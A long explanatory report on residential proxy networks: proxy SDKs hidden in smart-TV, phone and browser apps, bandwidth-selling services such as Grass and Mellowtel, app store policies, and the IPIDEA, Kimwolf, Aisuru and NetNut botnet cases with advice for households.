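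More recent academic work shows that disguised code makes such counts difficult. Clark and colleagues took an existing tool that looks for known library code and ran it on their collection of Android proxy apps. It never named the wrong proxy company, but it recognised the SDK in only 52 percent of the apps. They also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to recognise proxy apps by the structure of their code. When they set it to catch 95 percent of known proxy apps, it also flagged 5.2 percent of 4,887 ordinary apps from Google Play. If proxy SDKs are as rare there as the 2021 study suggests, most of those were false alarms. They therefore recommend using the classifier to choose which apps to inspect, not as proof.

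### Proxy traffic in workplaces

Proxy software has also spread beyond homes. Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the network security company Infoblox, examined their customers' DNS records in June 2026. Devices use DNS to look up the IP address for a website's name, so these records show which names the devices on a network have looked up. More than 65 percent of Infoblox's cloud customers had looked up names connected with residential proxy services during 2026, and more than half had looked up Bright Data's. The share exceeded 90 percent among pharmaceutical and food companies and 60 percent among banks and government bodies.

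The 65 percent figure includes a company even if the only device involved was one visitor's phone, so it doesn't show how many devices were involved. It also covers domain names used to buy proxy access as well as those used to run exit nodes, so a retailer that pays Bright Data to check competitors' prices would count. Sundvall and Brunsdon say they could not determine how much of the use was intentional. They mention televisions as one possible source, along with phone apps and browser extensions, but do not say how much each contributes. Infoblox sells a service that blocks such lookups, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

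The trend is more informative, although it has the same mix of causes. Monthly lookups grew from nearly 400 billion in January 2025 to more than 500 billion in April 2026. Sundvall and Brunsdon think scraping for AI training is a major reason, but DNS records can't be used to tell what proxy customers do with the pages they fetch.

Like households, employers risk being blamed for what a proxy customer does. A company whose office network carried an attack must prove that it only passed the traffic along, which can be slow and expensive.

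### What the app stores allow

Google Play has restricted proxy apps since June 2019. Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy allows an app to relay traffic for third parties only if this is its "primary, user-facing core purpose". A puzzle game with a proxy SDK therefore breaks the policy even if its consent screen is clear, but an app that openly pays people to share their bandwidth can comply. The policy covers third-party SDKs as well as the developer's own code.

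Amazon's *Device and System Abuse Policy*, last updated in September 2025, goes further. It prohibits apps that "facilitate proxy services to third parties", meaning anyone other than the device owner, with no exception for apps whose main purpose is to share bandwidth. Roku's position is known only from reporting. According to Sutter, The Verge reported that Roku bars developers from using Bright Data's SDK and similar services, and several Roku apps that contained the SDK disappeared after a journalist contacted the company.

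The Hacker News reports that Bright Data dropped Google's, Amazon's and Roku's platforms after these restrictions but still listed LG's and Samsung's in June 2026. The restrictions may help explain why the SDKs were so common in Spur's count, since Bright Data had fewer television platforms left. The Hacker News does not name Apple among the companies that restricted such software, and Include Security found Bright Data's SDK in iPhone apps that same month.

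Slashdot notes that LG had earlier called the SDK "not officially supported" and would not guarantee that it worked. At the time, LG's store carried hundreds of apps that contained it. PPC Land reports that Samsung's store had included one such app, the Pac-Man game Mnemonic examined, in its Editor's Choice section. Bright Data said in July that it operated within LG's and Samsung's terms. That claim had some basis, because Sutter had found no public rule against proxy SDKs at either company.

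Both manufacturers moved to restrict proxy apps that summer. In the week of 21 July, LG's senior vice president John Taylor told KrebsOnSecurity that a residential proxy network was "not an intended use for LG smart TVs". He said LG was asking developers to remove the proxy option and would suspend the apps of those who refused. On 3 August, the day Mnemonic published its study, Samsung told TechCrunch that it had already restricted new apps with proxy functions. TechSpot's *Samsung is removing smart TV apps that secretly turn users' internet connections* (2026) reports that Samsung was also writing a policy to ban proxy SDKs from its platform and working to remove existing apps that contained them.

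Google's policy depends on what the app is for, while Amazon and Samsung object to the proxying itself. Neither approach is based on consent, which Bright Data argues is the difference between a legitimate network and an abusive one. A general ban would exclude some viewers who understand the exchange and would rather share bandwidth than watch advertisements. Google's approach lets them install an app made for selling bandwidth, while keeping requests to share it out of games.

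LG and Samsung also have a commercial reason to act, though neither cited it. Both sell advertising on their televisions, and advertisers try to detect fake views partly by checking IP addresses against lists of known proxies. PPC Land points out that an exit node on the same home connection makes it harder to tell genuine viewing from fraud.

### How far the removals have gone

Neither LG nor Samsung has announced that it has finished. LG said in July that its review was "well underway now", and Samsung gave no completion date. PPC Land's report, revised in November, does not include the number of apps removed from either store. Someone could measure progress by repeating Spur's search on the current packages, but no one has published such a count.

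LG and Samsung also differ in what they want removed. LG wants developers to remove the proxy "option", which a developer might do by no longer offering it to viewers while leaving the dormant SDK in the app. Samsung says it will remove apps that contain the "components", which would include dormant code. Mnemonic found that a game company's server can activate a dormant SDK later, so an app that only withdrew the offer could still become a proxy.

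Google's experience with phones suggests that removing proxy apps can work but takes repeated effort. By late October 2019, 87 percent of the 963 apps in the 2021 study were no longer on Google Play, and by mid-November only ten of the remaining 129 still contained a proxy SDK. Google's new rule cannot explain all of this, because apps disappear from stores for many reasons and most of the missing apps had gone before the researchers began their weekly checks that August. The problem also came back, and in 2024 another group of apps was removed from Google Play after HUMAN Security's researchers found undisclosed proxy code in them, according to Help Net Security's *Apps secretly turning devices into proxy network nodes removed from Google Play*.

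Apps that leave one store may remain available elsewhere. Clark and colleagues looked for 1,508 known proxy apps on APKPure, an independent download site for Android, and found that 80 percent were no longer listed. They could still analyse 212, of which about 130 had a confirmed proxy SDK from the same company as before. They also checked other apps by 23 developers from their collection and confirmed proxy SDKs in 26 of those apps, so a store that removes one app may need to check the developer's others.

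Removing an app from a store also does not necessarily remove it from people's televisions. LG spoke of suspending apps and Samsung of removing those "currently available in our store", but neither said what would happen to copies that viewers had already installed. On a Samsung television, Bright Data's service can keep running after the viewer leaves the app, so an installed screensaver might keep relaying traffic after the store has removed it. According to Android Authority, Google updated Play Protect, Android's built-in security scanner, in July 2026 to alert users automatically to installed apps that contain the SDK of NetNut, another proxy network. LG and Samsung have announced no comparable warning for television owners.

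## Browser extensions and apps that pay users for bandwidth

Computers can also become exit nodes through browser extensions and through apps that pay users for spare bandwidth. Two such services, Mellowtel and Grass, describe their business as supplying web data to AI companies. Mellowtel offers a code library that developers add to their browser extensions for a share of the revenue. Grass recruits people directly and rewards them with points.

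### What Mellowtel did in the browser

John Tuckner, founder of the security firm Secure Annex, found Mellowtel's library in 245 browser extensions (Cimpanu, *Browser extensions hijacked for web scraping botnet*, 2025). According to CyberInsider, 129 of these were for Edge, 71 for Firefox and 45 for Chrome in early July 2025, and together they had about a million active installations. There may have been far fewer exit nodes, because the library was supposed to stay inactive until a user opted in. Neither report includes the number of users who did.

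Bright Data's SDK relays a customer's encrypted traffic without decrypting it, but Mellowtel's library made the browser fetch the page itself. The library waited until the user was inactive, loaded the target website in a hidden iframe, which displays one web page inside another, and sent the contents to a remote server. The website's operator saw a visit from a real browser at a home IP address.

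Many websites block their pages from loading inside another page's frame. They do this with security headers, which are instructions sent with a page that limit what the browser may do with it. Mellowtel's library removed these headers and later restored them. Its creator, Arslan Ali, conceded in *Responding to ArsTechnica (Condé Naste) and 'Mellow-Drama' Articles* that this left "a small window of vulnerability" of around 30 seconds.

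In a second reply, *The Road Ahead*, Ali argued that the danger was mostly theoretical because the library changed only pages inside frames, so an attacker would have to lure the user to a malicious site within those seconds. The attacker might then try clickjacking, in which a site places an invisible copy of a real page, such as a bank's, over something the user wants to click. Ali's argument makes large-scale attacks seem unlikely, but the original rule applied to frames from every website, including those unrelated to the scraping job. He said Mellowtel had since restricted it to the page requested.

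Cimpanu reports that Tuckner also worried about workplaces, because an extension in an employee's browser could run malicious code in the company's internal systems. Ali's main safeguard was that the hidden frame carried none of the user's cookies or logins. That protects personal accounts, but it would not protect an internal page that any computer on the office network can open.

### The link to Olostep

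Tuckner believed that Mellowtel supplied Olostep, a scraping company that advertised up to 100,000 simultaneous requests and the ability to avoid bot detection. Ali confirmed that customers used Mellowtel's technology through Olostep. He also co-founded Olostep, according to its short profile of him, *Arslan Ali*. He described the customers as young AI companies in San Francisco and New York with prominent investors, but did not name them. He said he had kept the two services separate so that they would be harder to attack and he could approve each customer by hand.

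The separation also made it harder for users to find out who was paying for their connection. Mellowtel's consent text mentioned "trusted AI labs & startups" but not Olostep. Olostep now presents itself as a supplier of web data to AI agents, and its other co-founder, Hamza Ali, does not mention Mellowtel in his company profile, *About Olostep*.

Users also got an incomplete account of what their bandwidth was for. According to the consent text, AI companies would use it to train their models. In his reply, Arslan Ali instead emphasised live retrieval and gave ChatGPT's search as an example, without calling OpenAI a customer. Some users might be happy to support both uses, but the consent text covered only training.

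According to the same text, Mellowtel collected no personal information, "not even anonymized data". But under its *Terms of Service*, Mellowtel uses each person's IP address to work out their country and prevent abuse. Mellowtel says it hashes the address (converts it into a code) and does not use it to identify anyone.

### Consent that nobody checked

Mellowtel required developers to ask users before activating the library, but at first it did not check whether they did. Ali accepted this criticism from Tuckner. A developer could opt all users in without asking, or write a script that pressed the consent button for them. Ali said that Mellowtel would send no scraping jobs to any extension, new or existing, until someone had reviewed its consent screen.

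Ali was less willing to criticise unclear wording. Idle Forest, an extension that promised to fund tree planting, asked users to agree to share their bandwidth by pressing "Start Planting". Ali said the button could be more explicit but was justified because the extension's website, store listing and video all explained the bandwidth sharing. Those explanations would inform only users who had read or watched them.

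In his second reply, Ali called any extension that bypassed consent "malware". He wrote that some developers had copied the library, whose code was public, and used it without asking users. Mellowtel was therefore considering making the code private, although Ali had earlier cited its openness as a reason to trust it. He also promised regular reviews. Under the terms of service, however, Mellowtel "may, but is not obligated to" carry out reviews, and developers are "solely responsible" for consent.

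The browser companies acted against some extensions, but accounts of the first removals differ. CyberInsider says Google had removed 12 of the 45 Chrome extensions by early July 2025. Cimpanu also counts 12, but says their developers had removed the library after browser makers began to crack down. Eight Edge extensions and two Firefox extensions had also been removed or had dropped the library, leaving 223 of the 245.

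Ali later explained that stores had removed some extensions as malware because they did not ask users for consent. Firefox objected because it did not support the type of frame that kept out cookies, so a scraping job might have exposed a user's logged-in accounts. Chrome also requires an extension to have a single purpose, much as Google Play allows proxy apps only if proxying is their main function. Mellowtel responded with a separate Chrome extension whose only purpose was to share bandwidth in support of a chosen developer.

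### How Grass pays its users

Grass presents itself as the honest alternative to software hidden in free apps. Its co-founder, Andrej Radonjic, said in a February 2025 press release on Business Wire that companies had "stolen" people's bandwidth by paying developers to "sneak software into your free apps". People install Grass on a computer or phone, and Grass says they can pause or stop sharing at any time.

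In the 2024 version of its *FAQ*, Grass told users that it compiled datasets from public websites and sold them to AI labs for training. It compared taking part to "your computer checking a random website every once in a while" and called the service "entirely legal and entirely safe".

Users earn points, which Grass uses to distribute a cryptocurrency token. As Grass (2025) explained when it revised the system that October, people get "uptime points" for staying connected and "network points" when customers' traffic passes through their device. Grass divides one million network points among its users each day:

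network points = 1,000,000 × (data the user carried ÷ data all users carried)

In the company's example, a device that carries 10 GB out of 100,000 GB earns 100 points. If total traffic doubled the next day, the same 10 GB would earn 50 points. Users therefore earn fewer network points per gigabyte as Grass's traffic grows, and they gain from that growth only if each point becomes worth more. Location also matters, because a customer who wants to see American pages needs American connections. Grass does not guarantee that anyone will earn network points.

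Users also earn points by recruiting others. Under the 2024 rules, they received 20 percent of the points earned by each person they recruited, 10 percent of the points earned by those people's recruits, and 5 percent of the points earned at the next level down. This rewards users for spreading the app whether or not they explain its risks.

Grass distributed 100 million tokens in its first payout, and Blockworks' *Solana wallets buckle as 2.8M addresses angle for Grass airdrop* reports that 2.8 million cryptocurrency addresses sought a share. An equal split would have given each address about 36 tokens. Those would have been worth about $11 on 8 August 2026, at $0.30 per token (Kearing, 2026, *Grass Trading 3.3% Lower Over Last 7 Days (GRASS)*), and $27 on 3 October, at $0.75 per token (Johansen, 2026, *Grass Trading 45.4% Higher Over Last 7 Days (GRASS)*). Actual payments depended on points,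 so heavy users and successful recruiters would have received more than most.

People who joined later did not know what their points were worth. In mid-2026, Grass had still not confirmed the details of a second payout, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

### Who buys from Grass

Grass had 8.5 million monthly users in October 2025 and worked with about 20 companies, as well as universities and nonprofits, according to Blockworks' *DePIN Grass raises $10M from Polychain, Tribe Capital*. Radonjic said AI companies were buying data to train video and text-to-speech models, and that he wanted Grass to expand into live retrieval. Boris Revsin of Tribe Capital said Grass's clients included "the largest AI labs", but he did not name any, and his firm had a financial interest in the claim as an investor in Grass.

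In May 2026, the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz (2026) put Grass's revenue from AI companies at $12.8 million a quarter. It also repeated the 8.5 million figure, but for "nodes" rather than users, so the number may have been old. If both figures are right, Grass earns about $1.50 per node per quarter from these sales, before costs. Larger rewards would have to come from people buying the token, whose price depends on what they expect Grass to become.

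Grass's descriptions of its buyers have also varied. The 2024 FAQ mentioned only AI training. In June 2025, Grass said that "verified institutions" would route web requests through users' connections, and gave price comparison and advertisement checks as examples of why companies need this. An earlier company article, which DePIN Hub reposted as *Beyond AI*, said AI labs were only a few of the many businesses buying bandwidth. Someone who joined to help train AI may therefore have had their connection used for a retailer's price checks.

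### How bandwidth passes between companies

Even an app that pays its users may depend on another company's software and customers. People install Perceptron, a browser extension, to earn money from their bandwidth. Ali said that Mellowtel powered Perceptron's "underlying engine" but that the two companies had no other ties. By his account of the business, an AI company could pay Olostep for a web page, and Mellowtel's software would fetch it through the browser of someone who had signed up with Perceptron. That person would learn little about the buyer from their agreement with Perceptron.

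Massive, one of the three companies whose SDKs Spur found in television apps, sells to other proxy companies under a standard contract. Its licence lets subscribers build its residential IP service into the proxy services they offer their own customers (Massive, 2025). A device owner who accepts Massive's terms may therefore carry traffic for a customer of a company they have never heard of.

### What Gen found on home computers

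According to *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026), the security company Gen searched the Windows computers it protects for proxy software and identified programs linked to 18 proxy companies. Bright Data had about 1.47 million active users, Hola 664,000 and NetNut 474,000, and these three accounted for roughly 94 percent of the total. Honeygain, which openly pays people for bandwidth, had about 68,000.

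These figures suggest that paid apps supply a small part of the market, but Bright Data's total may include people it pays through EarnApp. Grass claims 8.5 million users but is not among the five largest companies in Gen's count. The claim could still be true, because Gen left out phones and may not have looked for Grass's software.

Gen also surveyed American consumers and found that only 8.8 percent correctly identified how residential proxies work, while 17.2 percent said they currently used an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth. The second figure seems too high. It would mean more than 40 million American adults, but Gen found only about 56,000 people using proxy software on the American computers it protects. Use on phones may explain part of the difference, but some respondents were probably thinking of another kind of rewards app.

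After Gen explained what the software did, 76.5 percent of survey respondents said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic passing through their home. Gen sells products that block such threats, and people who express concern in a survey might still accept the money. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether a short phrase such as "unused internet" gives people enough information to decide.

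### Payment and a consent screen compared

Paying users for bandwidth makes it easier for them to see what they are exchanging. People install Grass to sell bandwidth, whereas television viewers encounter Bright Data's consent screen when they are trying to play a game. Paid users can also compare the reward with the cost of their connection and leave if the reward is too low. Mellowtel's ordinary extensions were closer to the television apps, because the developer received 55 percent of the revenue and the user got a free extension.

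Users can be paid without learning whose traffic they carry or what it is for. Grass's parent company, Wynd, tells users it can see everything its buyers do, according to DePIN Hub's *Grass 102*, another reposted company article. But the rewards dashboard, as Grass describes it, shows users their points, referrals and past earnings, but not the buyers or the websites they visited.

Wynd also says it vets buyers and makes them accept liability for what they do, so there is "no way anything could happen to you". A contract between Wynd and a buyer may help decide who pays for damage afterwards, but it does not prevent the blocking and suspicion that the FBI warns households about.

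As with televisions, one person's agreement does not cover the rest of the household. Under Grass's 2024 rules, accounts on the same Wi-Fi network had to share a single day's worth of uptime. Grass therefore treated the household as one seller for payment, but needed only one adult's agreement to use the connection.

The internet provider has not agreed either, and its terms may forbid customers to share or resell the connection. Mellowtel tells users to check those terms and to opt out if they are unsure, and it accepts no liability if they get it wrong.

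## IPIDEA, Kimwolf and the exposure of home networks

A residential proxy should only carry a customer's traffic out to the internet, but if the proxy company's filters fail, the customer can also reach other devices in the home. In late 2025, criminals exploited this weakness, mainly through the network of the Chinese company IPIDEA, to build Kimwolf, a botnet of about two million devices. Google acted against IPIDEA in January 2026.

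### One operator behind many brands

Customers could buy access to IPIDEA's network under names such as 922 Proxy, ABC Proxy, LunaProxy and PyProxy, which looked like competing companies. Google's announcement, *No Place Like Home Network* (28 January 2026), calls it the world's largest residential proxy network. Google found that the same people controlled more than a dozen proxy and VPN brands, according to SecurityWeek. IPinfo, which collects data about IP addresses, separately noticed that five of the brands used the same network operator for their servers, according to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*. This would be weak evidence by itself, because unrelated companies can rent from the same host, but it agrees with Google's finding.

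IPIDEA recruited devices through four SDKs, Castar, Earn, Hex and Packet, which it marketed to makers of apps for Android, iPhones, Windows and LG televisions. It paid developers for each download, according to The Hacker News (2026). Developers could earn money from people who had never seen a consent screen, whereas Bright Data pays for each user who agrees. Google said that many of the malicious apps it analyzed did not disclose that they enrolled devices in the network. It also said that proxy companies' claims to obtain addresses ethically were "often incorrect or overstated".

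In one week of January 2026, more than 550 of the threat groups that Google tracks used IPIDEA's exit nodes, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that they used the home IP addresses to get into organizations' cloud services and internal systems, and for password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts). The number of groups shows that vetting by IPIDEA and its resellers kept out very few of the people it should have stopped. It does not measure how much of IPIDEA's traffic was criminal, since ordinary scrapers used the same network.

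Google took legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). It also set Play Protect to warn users about Android apps with IPIDEA's code, remove those apps and block new installations. Help Net Security reports more than 600 such apps. Google said it had cut the pool of devices by millions, and the Wall Street Journal expected IPIDEA to lose more than nine million, according to Dubois's *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers*.

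Play Protect runs only on devices that Google has certified, so it could not help owners of the cheap, unofficial Android boxes that made up much of the network. On those boxes, the seizures cut the proxy software off from its operators but left it installed. Bitsight later observed that demand for proxies had moved quickly to other services.

### How Kimwolf's operators got into homes

Many manufacturers rely on the home router to keep strangers out, and let their products accept commands from other devices on the home network without a password. When an exit node forwards a stranger's request to one of these products, the request appears to come from inside the network.

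Most proxy companies therefore refuse requests for local addresses. Benjamin Brundage, a student at the Rochester Institute of Technology and the founder of the security startup Synthient, discovered that Kimwolf's operators had found a way around IPIDEA's filter. The operators used IPIDEA's proxies to search homes for devices that needed no password and installed malware on them. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* says this happened within minutes of a vulnerable device joining the pool.

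The easiest targets were unofficial Android television boxes and digital photo frames. The boxes cost between $40 and $400, and sellers often advertised them for watching paid channels for free, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Their makers had left a factory maintenance feature switched on that gave anyone on the same network full control of the device. Synthient found that 67 percent of the exposed Android devices in IPIDEA's pool accepted commands without a password.

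Many boxes also left the factory with a proxy SDK already installed, which Synthient confirmed by buying several. In those homes the box was both the exit node and the infected device, so the attackers did not have to move to a second one. In other homes they could have started from a phone. KrebsOnSecurity gives the example of a guest who joins the Wi-Fi with a proxy app on their phone and leaves a few days later, by which time a photo frame and a television box in the home are infected. Synthient's total of two million devices does not show how many were infected through another device in the home.

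Estimates of Kimwolf's size also vary. Synthient counted about 12 million IP addresses a week but estimated just over two million devices, because home IP addresses change often. The Chinese security firm XLab put the number at 1.8 million or more. US prosecutors later alleged "over a million", according to The Record. An exact count is difficult because many boxes are switched off at any time. Brundage told KrebsOnSecurity that after one attempt to shut down Kimwolf's servers, it grew from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days, just by going through IPIDEA's exit nodes again.

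Some of the attempts reached workplaces. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on 20 January that nearly a quarter of Infoblox's customers had a device that looked up a domain linked to Kimwolf. Infoblox cautioned that a lookup showed only that somebody had used the device to scan the local network. The scan would have found nothing to infect if every device nearby required a password. Synthient also found IPIDEA exit nodes at 33,000 university and college addresses and almost 8,000 government addresses. An attacker could have entered through these nodes, but they were not confirmed infections.

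Brundage warned 11 proxy companies on 17 December 2025. IPIDEA's security officer replied that the service did not allow access to local addresses "by design" and blamed an old testing module that had not inherited the restrictions. The company blocked this access by the end of the month, and Brundage said the fix appeared to work. Riley Kilmer, a founder of Spur, confirmed that IPIDEA and all its resellers had until then given customers unfiltered access to the local network.

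According to Synthient, IPIDEA had no involvement with Kimwolf's operators, who named one of their files after an IPIDEA brand to suggest a connection. Even so, the company had reason to know of the danger. In 2022, researchers at the University of Sherbrooke warned that customers of 911S5, another proxy service, could explore the networks behind its exit nodes. Brundage and Kilmer both believe that IPIDEA is a later version of 911S5. The United States arrested 911S5's alleged operator in May 2024, and Kilmer sees the name of IPIDEA's 922 Proxy brand as a sign that it wanted 911S5's customers.

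### Aisuru and the arrests

Kimwolf's operators earned money by renting out the infected devices, both as proxies and for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Aisuru, an older botnet, had already combined the two businesses. It appeared in August 2024 and infected at least 700,000 devices, such as home routers and security cameras. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in October that Aisuru's operators had changed their malware to make the devices easier to rent to proxy companies. Proxy rental brought in steady money and drew less attention than DDoS attacks, which had attracted police interest on two continents.

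Experts told KrebsOnSecurity that cheap proxies from Aisuru and other sources were being used to collect data for AI on a large scale. The most specific evidence came from Brundage, who found that the address pool of a company advertising plentiful bandwidth to scrapers matched the addresses he had already traced to Aisuru. Scraping companies could therefore buy access to hijacked devices. KrebsOnSecurity does not name any AI developer that used them. It also corrected its initial figures for the growth of proxy networks because Spur had mixed home devices with non-residential addresses.

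Kimwolf's bandwidth was also cheap. Maskify, which Synthient says was heavily involved in selling it, charged 30 cents per gigabyte, compared with 49 cents for the cheapest service in the survey that Rijo cites. Synthient argues that resellers charging so little know what they are selling. It also saw several larger proxy companies mix Kimwolf devices into their own pools, so customers who paid more could still have used them without knowing.

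Researchers disagreed at first about whether the same people operated Aisuru and Kimwolf. Synthient calls Kimwolf the Android variant of Aisuru. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), XLab found shared code and, in December, saw one server distributing both, which it called "definitive evidence" of common control. A man who admitted to marketing Aisuru in its early days said rivals had since taken it over. His account could explain why the evidence had looked inconsistent, but he had an obvious motive to distance himself from the later attacks.

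On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. US investigators seized domains and servers. The department accuses JackSkid's operators, as well as Kimwolf's, of infecting devices that a firewall would normally protect, so the method had spread beyond one group.

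Ontario police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May. US prosecutors allege that he ran Kimwolf and charged him with one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). He also faces three charges in Canada. Butler had earlier denied being "Dort", the name Kimwolf's operator used online. The arrest and the seizures did not secure the television boxes, which still accept commands from anyone who can get onto the same network.

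### What a device owner risks

Attacks from inside the home are the best-documented risk to owners. Synthient captured the malware, Spur confirmed that the route through IPIDEA worked, and the Justice Department describes the same kind of target. Google Threat Intelligence Group also cites public reports of criminals using NetNut's network to infect devices. But Kimwolf's operators wanted the devices' internet connections, and Synthient does not describe them taking a family's files or watching its cameras. KrebsOnSecurity warns that an attacker could also change a router's settings to send the family to fake websites. The Sherbrooke researchers thought something similar was possible through 911S5, but neither source reports that Kimwolf's operators did it.

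There is less evidence about how often owners get the blame for a stranger's traffic. The FBI describes how a criminal with a stolen bank password can rent a home IP address in the victim's city, so that the bank is less likely to find the login suspicious. If the bank later investigates, its records will lead to the household that carried the connection. Google's count of 550 threat groups leaves little doubt that criminals use homes in this way. However, neither the FBI's warning nor Google's July report describes a household that police questioned or a bank accused.

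Google also warns that websites and internet providers may flag or block the family's own traffic, but does not say how often this happens. The risk is plausible because companies such as Synthient sell data that helps websites recognise proxies. Infected devices average about six addresses each per week, based on Synthient's figures. A block could therefore affect another household that later receives the address, while the household with the infected box gets a new, unblocked one.

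Bright Data says it uses an average of 50 MB a day per device, which would go unnoticed in most homes. A botnet can use far more bandwidth during a DDoS attack. Kimwolf's largest attacks came close to 30 terabits per second, which would be about 15 megabits per second from each device if two million took part equally. Some home connections cannot upload that fast.

Outgoing attacks also affected people who had no infected device. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, wrote that attacks of more than 1.5 terabits per second from Aisuru devices had disrupted several broadband providers and caused some of their equipment to fail. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the neighbours of infected customers sometimes had slower or interrupted service. The harm to providers is well documented, but nobody has published a comparable measurement of what individual households lost.

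### Whether consent makes a network safer

Even when an owner has genuinely agreed to carry the traffic, the proxy company's customers may be able to reach other devices in the home, such as a printer. That depends on the company's filters, which can be poor even if its consent screen is clear.

In June 2026, Spur analyzed television apps and looked for filters in their SDKs. Sutter reports that Bright Data's sample contained a list of local addresses that the SDK should not contact. Spur found no comparable list in its samples from Massive or from Honeygain, the Oxylabs subsidiary. In both, a server sends the television the address to connect to, so the owner has to rely on the company never to send a local one. Sutter points out that Bright Data's list also shows that the television can connect to local addresses and that only the company's own code prevents it.

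Massive told Spur that its technical controls were mainly on its servers, and that it checked whether customers had a legitimate business purpose. It does not decrypt or monitor their traffic, which it said would create security and liability problems. Oxylabs said it blocked local addresses on its servers and in the SDK, and that outside testers had checked this protection. It added that updates could take time to reach televisions because app stores must review them, which might explain why Spur's sample had no list. Bright Data discussed consent, audits and approved uses in its reply, but not the filter.

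Spur's finding does not prove that customers could get into homes through Massive or Oxylabs, because a filter on either company's server could stop a request before it reaches the television, and Spur does not report trying to send one. It may also be possible to get around the list in Bright Data's SDK. But a second filter on the device protects the owner if the first one fails, as IPIDEA's did even though the company said its service blocked local access by design.

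Oxylabs, which vets its customers and describes its network as consensual, had already faced a similar problem. After Brundage's warning in December 2025, it told KrebsOnSecurity that it had made changes to "eliminate the ability to bypass the blocklist" and reach private addresses, which means that customers could previously have got past its filter. Oxylabs said it had checked its records for the domains involved in the attacks and found no sign that anyone had used its network this way. Brundage also never saw Kimwolf's operators target any company except IPIDEA.

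Synthient says that all 11 companies it warned had the weakness to some degree, and that many allowed access to devices on the local network. Several of the companies were reselling IPIDEA's network, so the 11 failures were not independent. Synthient thinks the attackers preferred IPIDEA because it let them make every kind of connection, while the others had at least some restrictions. In *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, Brundage said that by July 2026 many of the bigger companies had acted to block such attacks, but resellers had been much slower.

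Customer checks are a better reason to think that some consent-based networks are safer. Spur, often a critic of the trade, acknowledged in 2025 that Bright Data and Oxylabs differed from most large proxy services because they held video calls with all customers and strictly prohibited resale. A criminal trying to explore home networks would find it harder to open an account with them than with an anonymous reseller. These checks protect device owners equally well whether or not the owners consented.

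Consent can also be false from the start, because a criminal who controls somebody else's television box can accept the consent screen. Synthient saw Kimwolf's malware install ByteConnect, an SDK from a company called Plainproxies that promised app makers "clean, ethical monetization". Synthient concluded that Plainproxies was paying Kimwolf's operators for these installations, as it would pay an app maker. Synthient's researchers connected to the SDK and saw a stream of credential stuffing, in which criminals try stolen passwords on many websites. Plainproxies did not reply to Synthient or KrebsOnSecurity, so it is unclear whether the company knew where the devices came from.

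### The FBI's advice to households

The FBI published its warning about residential proxies on 12 March 2026, a week before the action against the four botnets. It advised people to avoid streaming devices that promise free sports, television and films, to be careful with free VPNs, and not to download pirated games or software. It also recommended getting apps only from official stores and well-known publishers, installing updates promptly, and watching the home network for suspicious traffic. It said that anyone who suspects a proxy service has used their connection can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and should change their passwords.

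The advice about streaming devices is the most useful against Kimwolf, since about two-thirds of the devices it infected were television boxes with no built-in security. KrebsOnSecurity found such boxes for sale through Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart, so people cannot rely on a familiar shop to avoid them. Google suggests checking whether the manufacturer is on its list of official Android TV partners. Official app stores offer less protection than the FBI's advice implies, because Spur found many apps with proxy SDKs in LG's and Samsung's stores.

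Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, thinks most internet users, and probably many security experts, could not follow the advice to watch their network, because they would have to record and interpret all of their home's traffic. Synthient offers a simpler test, a web page where visitors can check whether Synthient has seen their IP address among Kimwolf's. Because addresses change often, a clean result does not prove that a home is safe, and a match could have come from the address's previous user.

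The FBI tells businesses, but not households, to divide their networks so that an infected device cannot reach sensitive ones. Many home routers offer a guest network that does much the same. Putting visitors' phones and cheap gadgets on it would limit what an exit node could reach, but would not help if the television box is the exit node. Synthient advises anyone who finds an infected box to wipe or destroy it. Destroying it is safer because malware can survive a factory reset.

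## NetNut, XCPE and devices enrolled without consent

NetNut was one of the largest residential proxy networks and belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company whose shares trade on Nasdaq and in Tel Aviv. In June 2026, researchers linked NetNut to Popa, software that had been turning cheap Android television boxes into exit nodes for about four years. The FBI seized NetNut's domains on 2 July. Four months later, Google accused a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, of building malware called XCPE into more than 1.3 million boxes. In both cases, proxy companies that promise that device owners have consented appear to have gained devices whose owners had not.

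### How researchers came across Popa

Popa is a plugin for Vo1d, a botnet of unofficial Android television boxes. Krebs on Security (2026), which brought the findings together on 18 June, reports that Popa's only purpose seems to be to keep a box connected to a relay server, ready to pass on strangers' requests. Unlike most botnets, it does not appear to be built for attacks. The Chinese security firm XLab flagged at least nine of Popa's control domains in 2025.

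Qurium (2026), a non-profit that hosts websites for journalists and human rights defenders, found some of the same domains while trying to identify who had scraped a client's site in May from about 1.35 million IP addresses. According to the timeline in its *#Op NutCracker* (2026), Qurium named NetNut on 29 May and published its evidence about Popa on 18 June. Synthient and Nokia Deepfield, part of the telecoms company Nokia, released reports on the same day. Qurium had worked with both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

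### What ties Popa to NetNut

Qurium found several dozen domains that controlled Popa devices and moved between servers together, which suggests that one operator ran them. Dozens of apps for watching pirated video contained a reference to one of these domains. This is good evidence that the apps, the boxes and the control servers belonged to one system, but it doesn't identify the owner.

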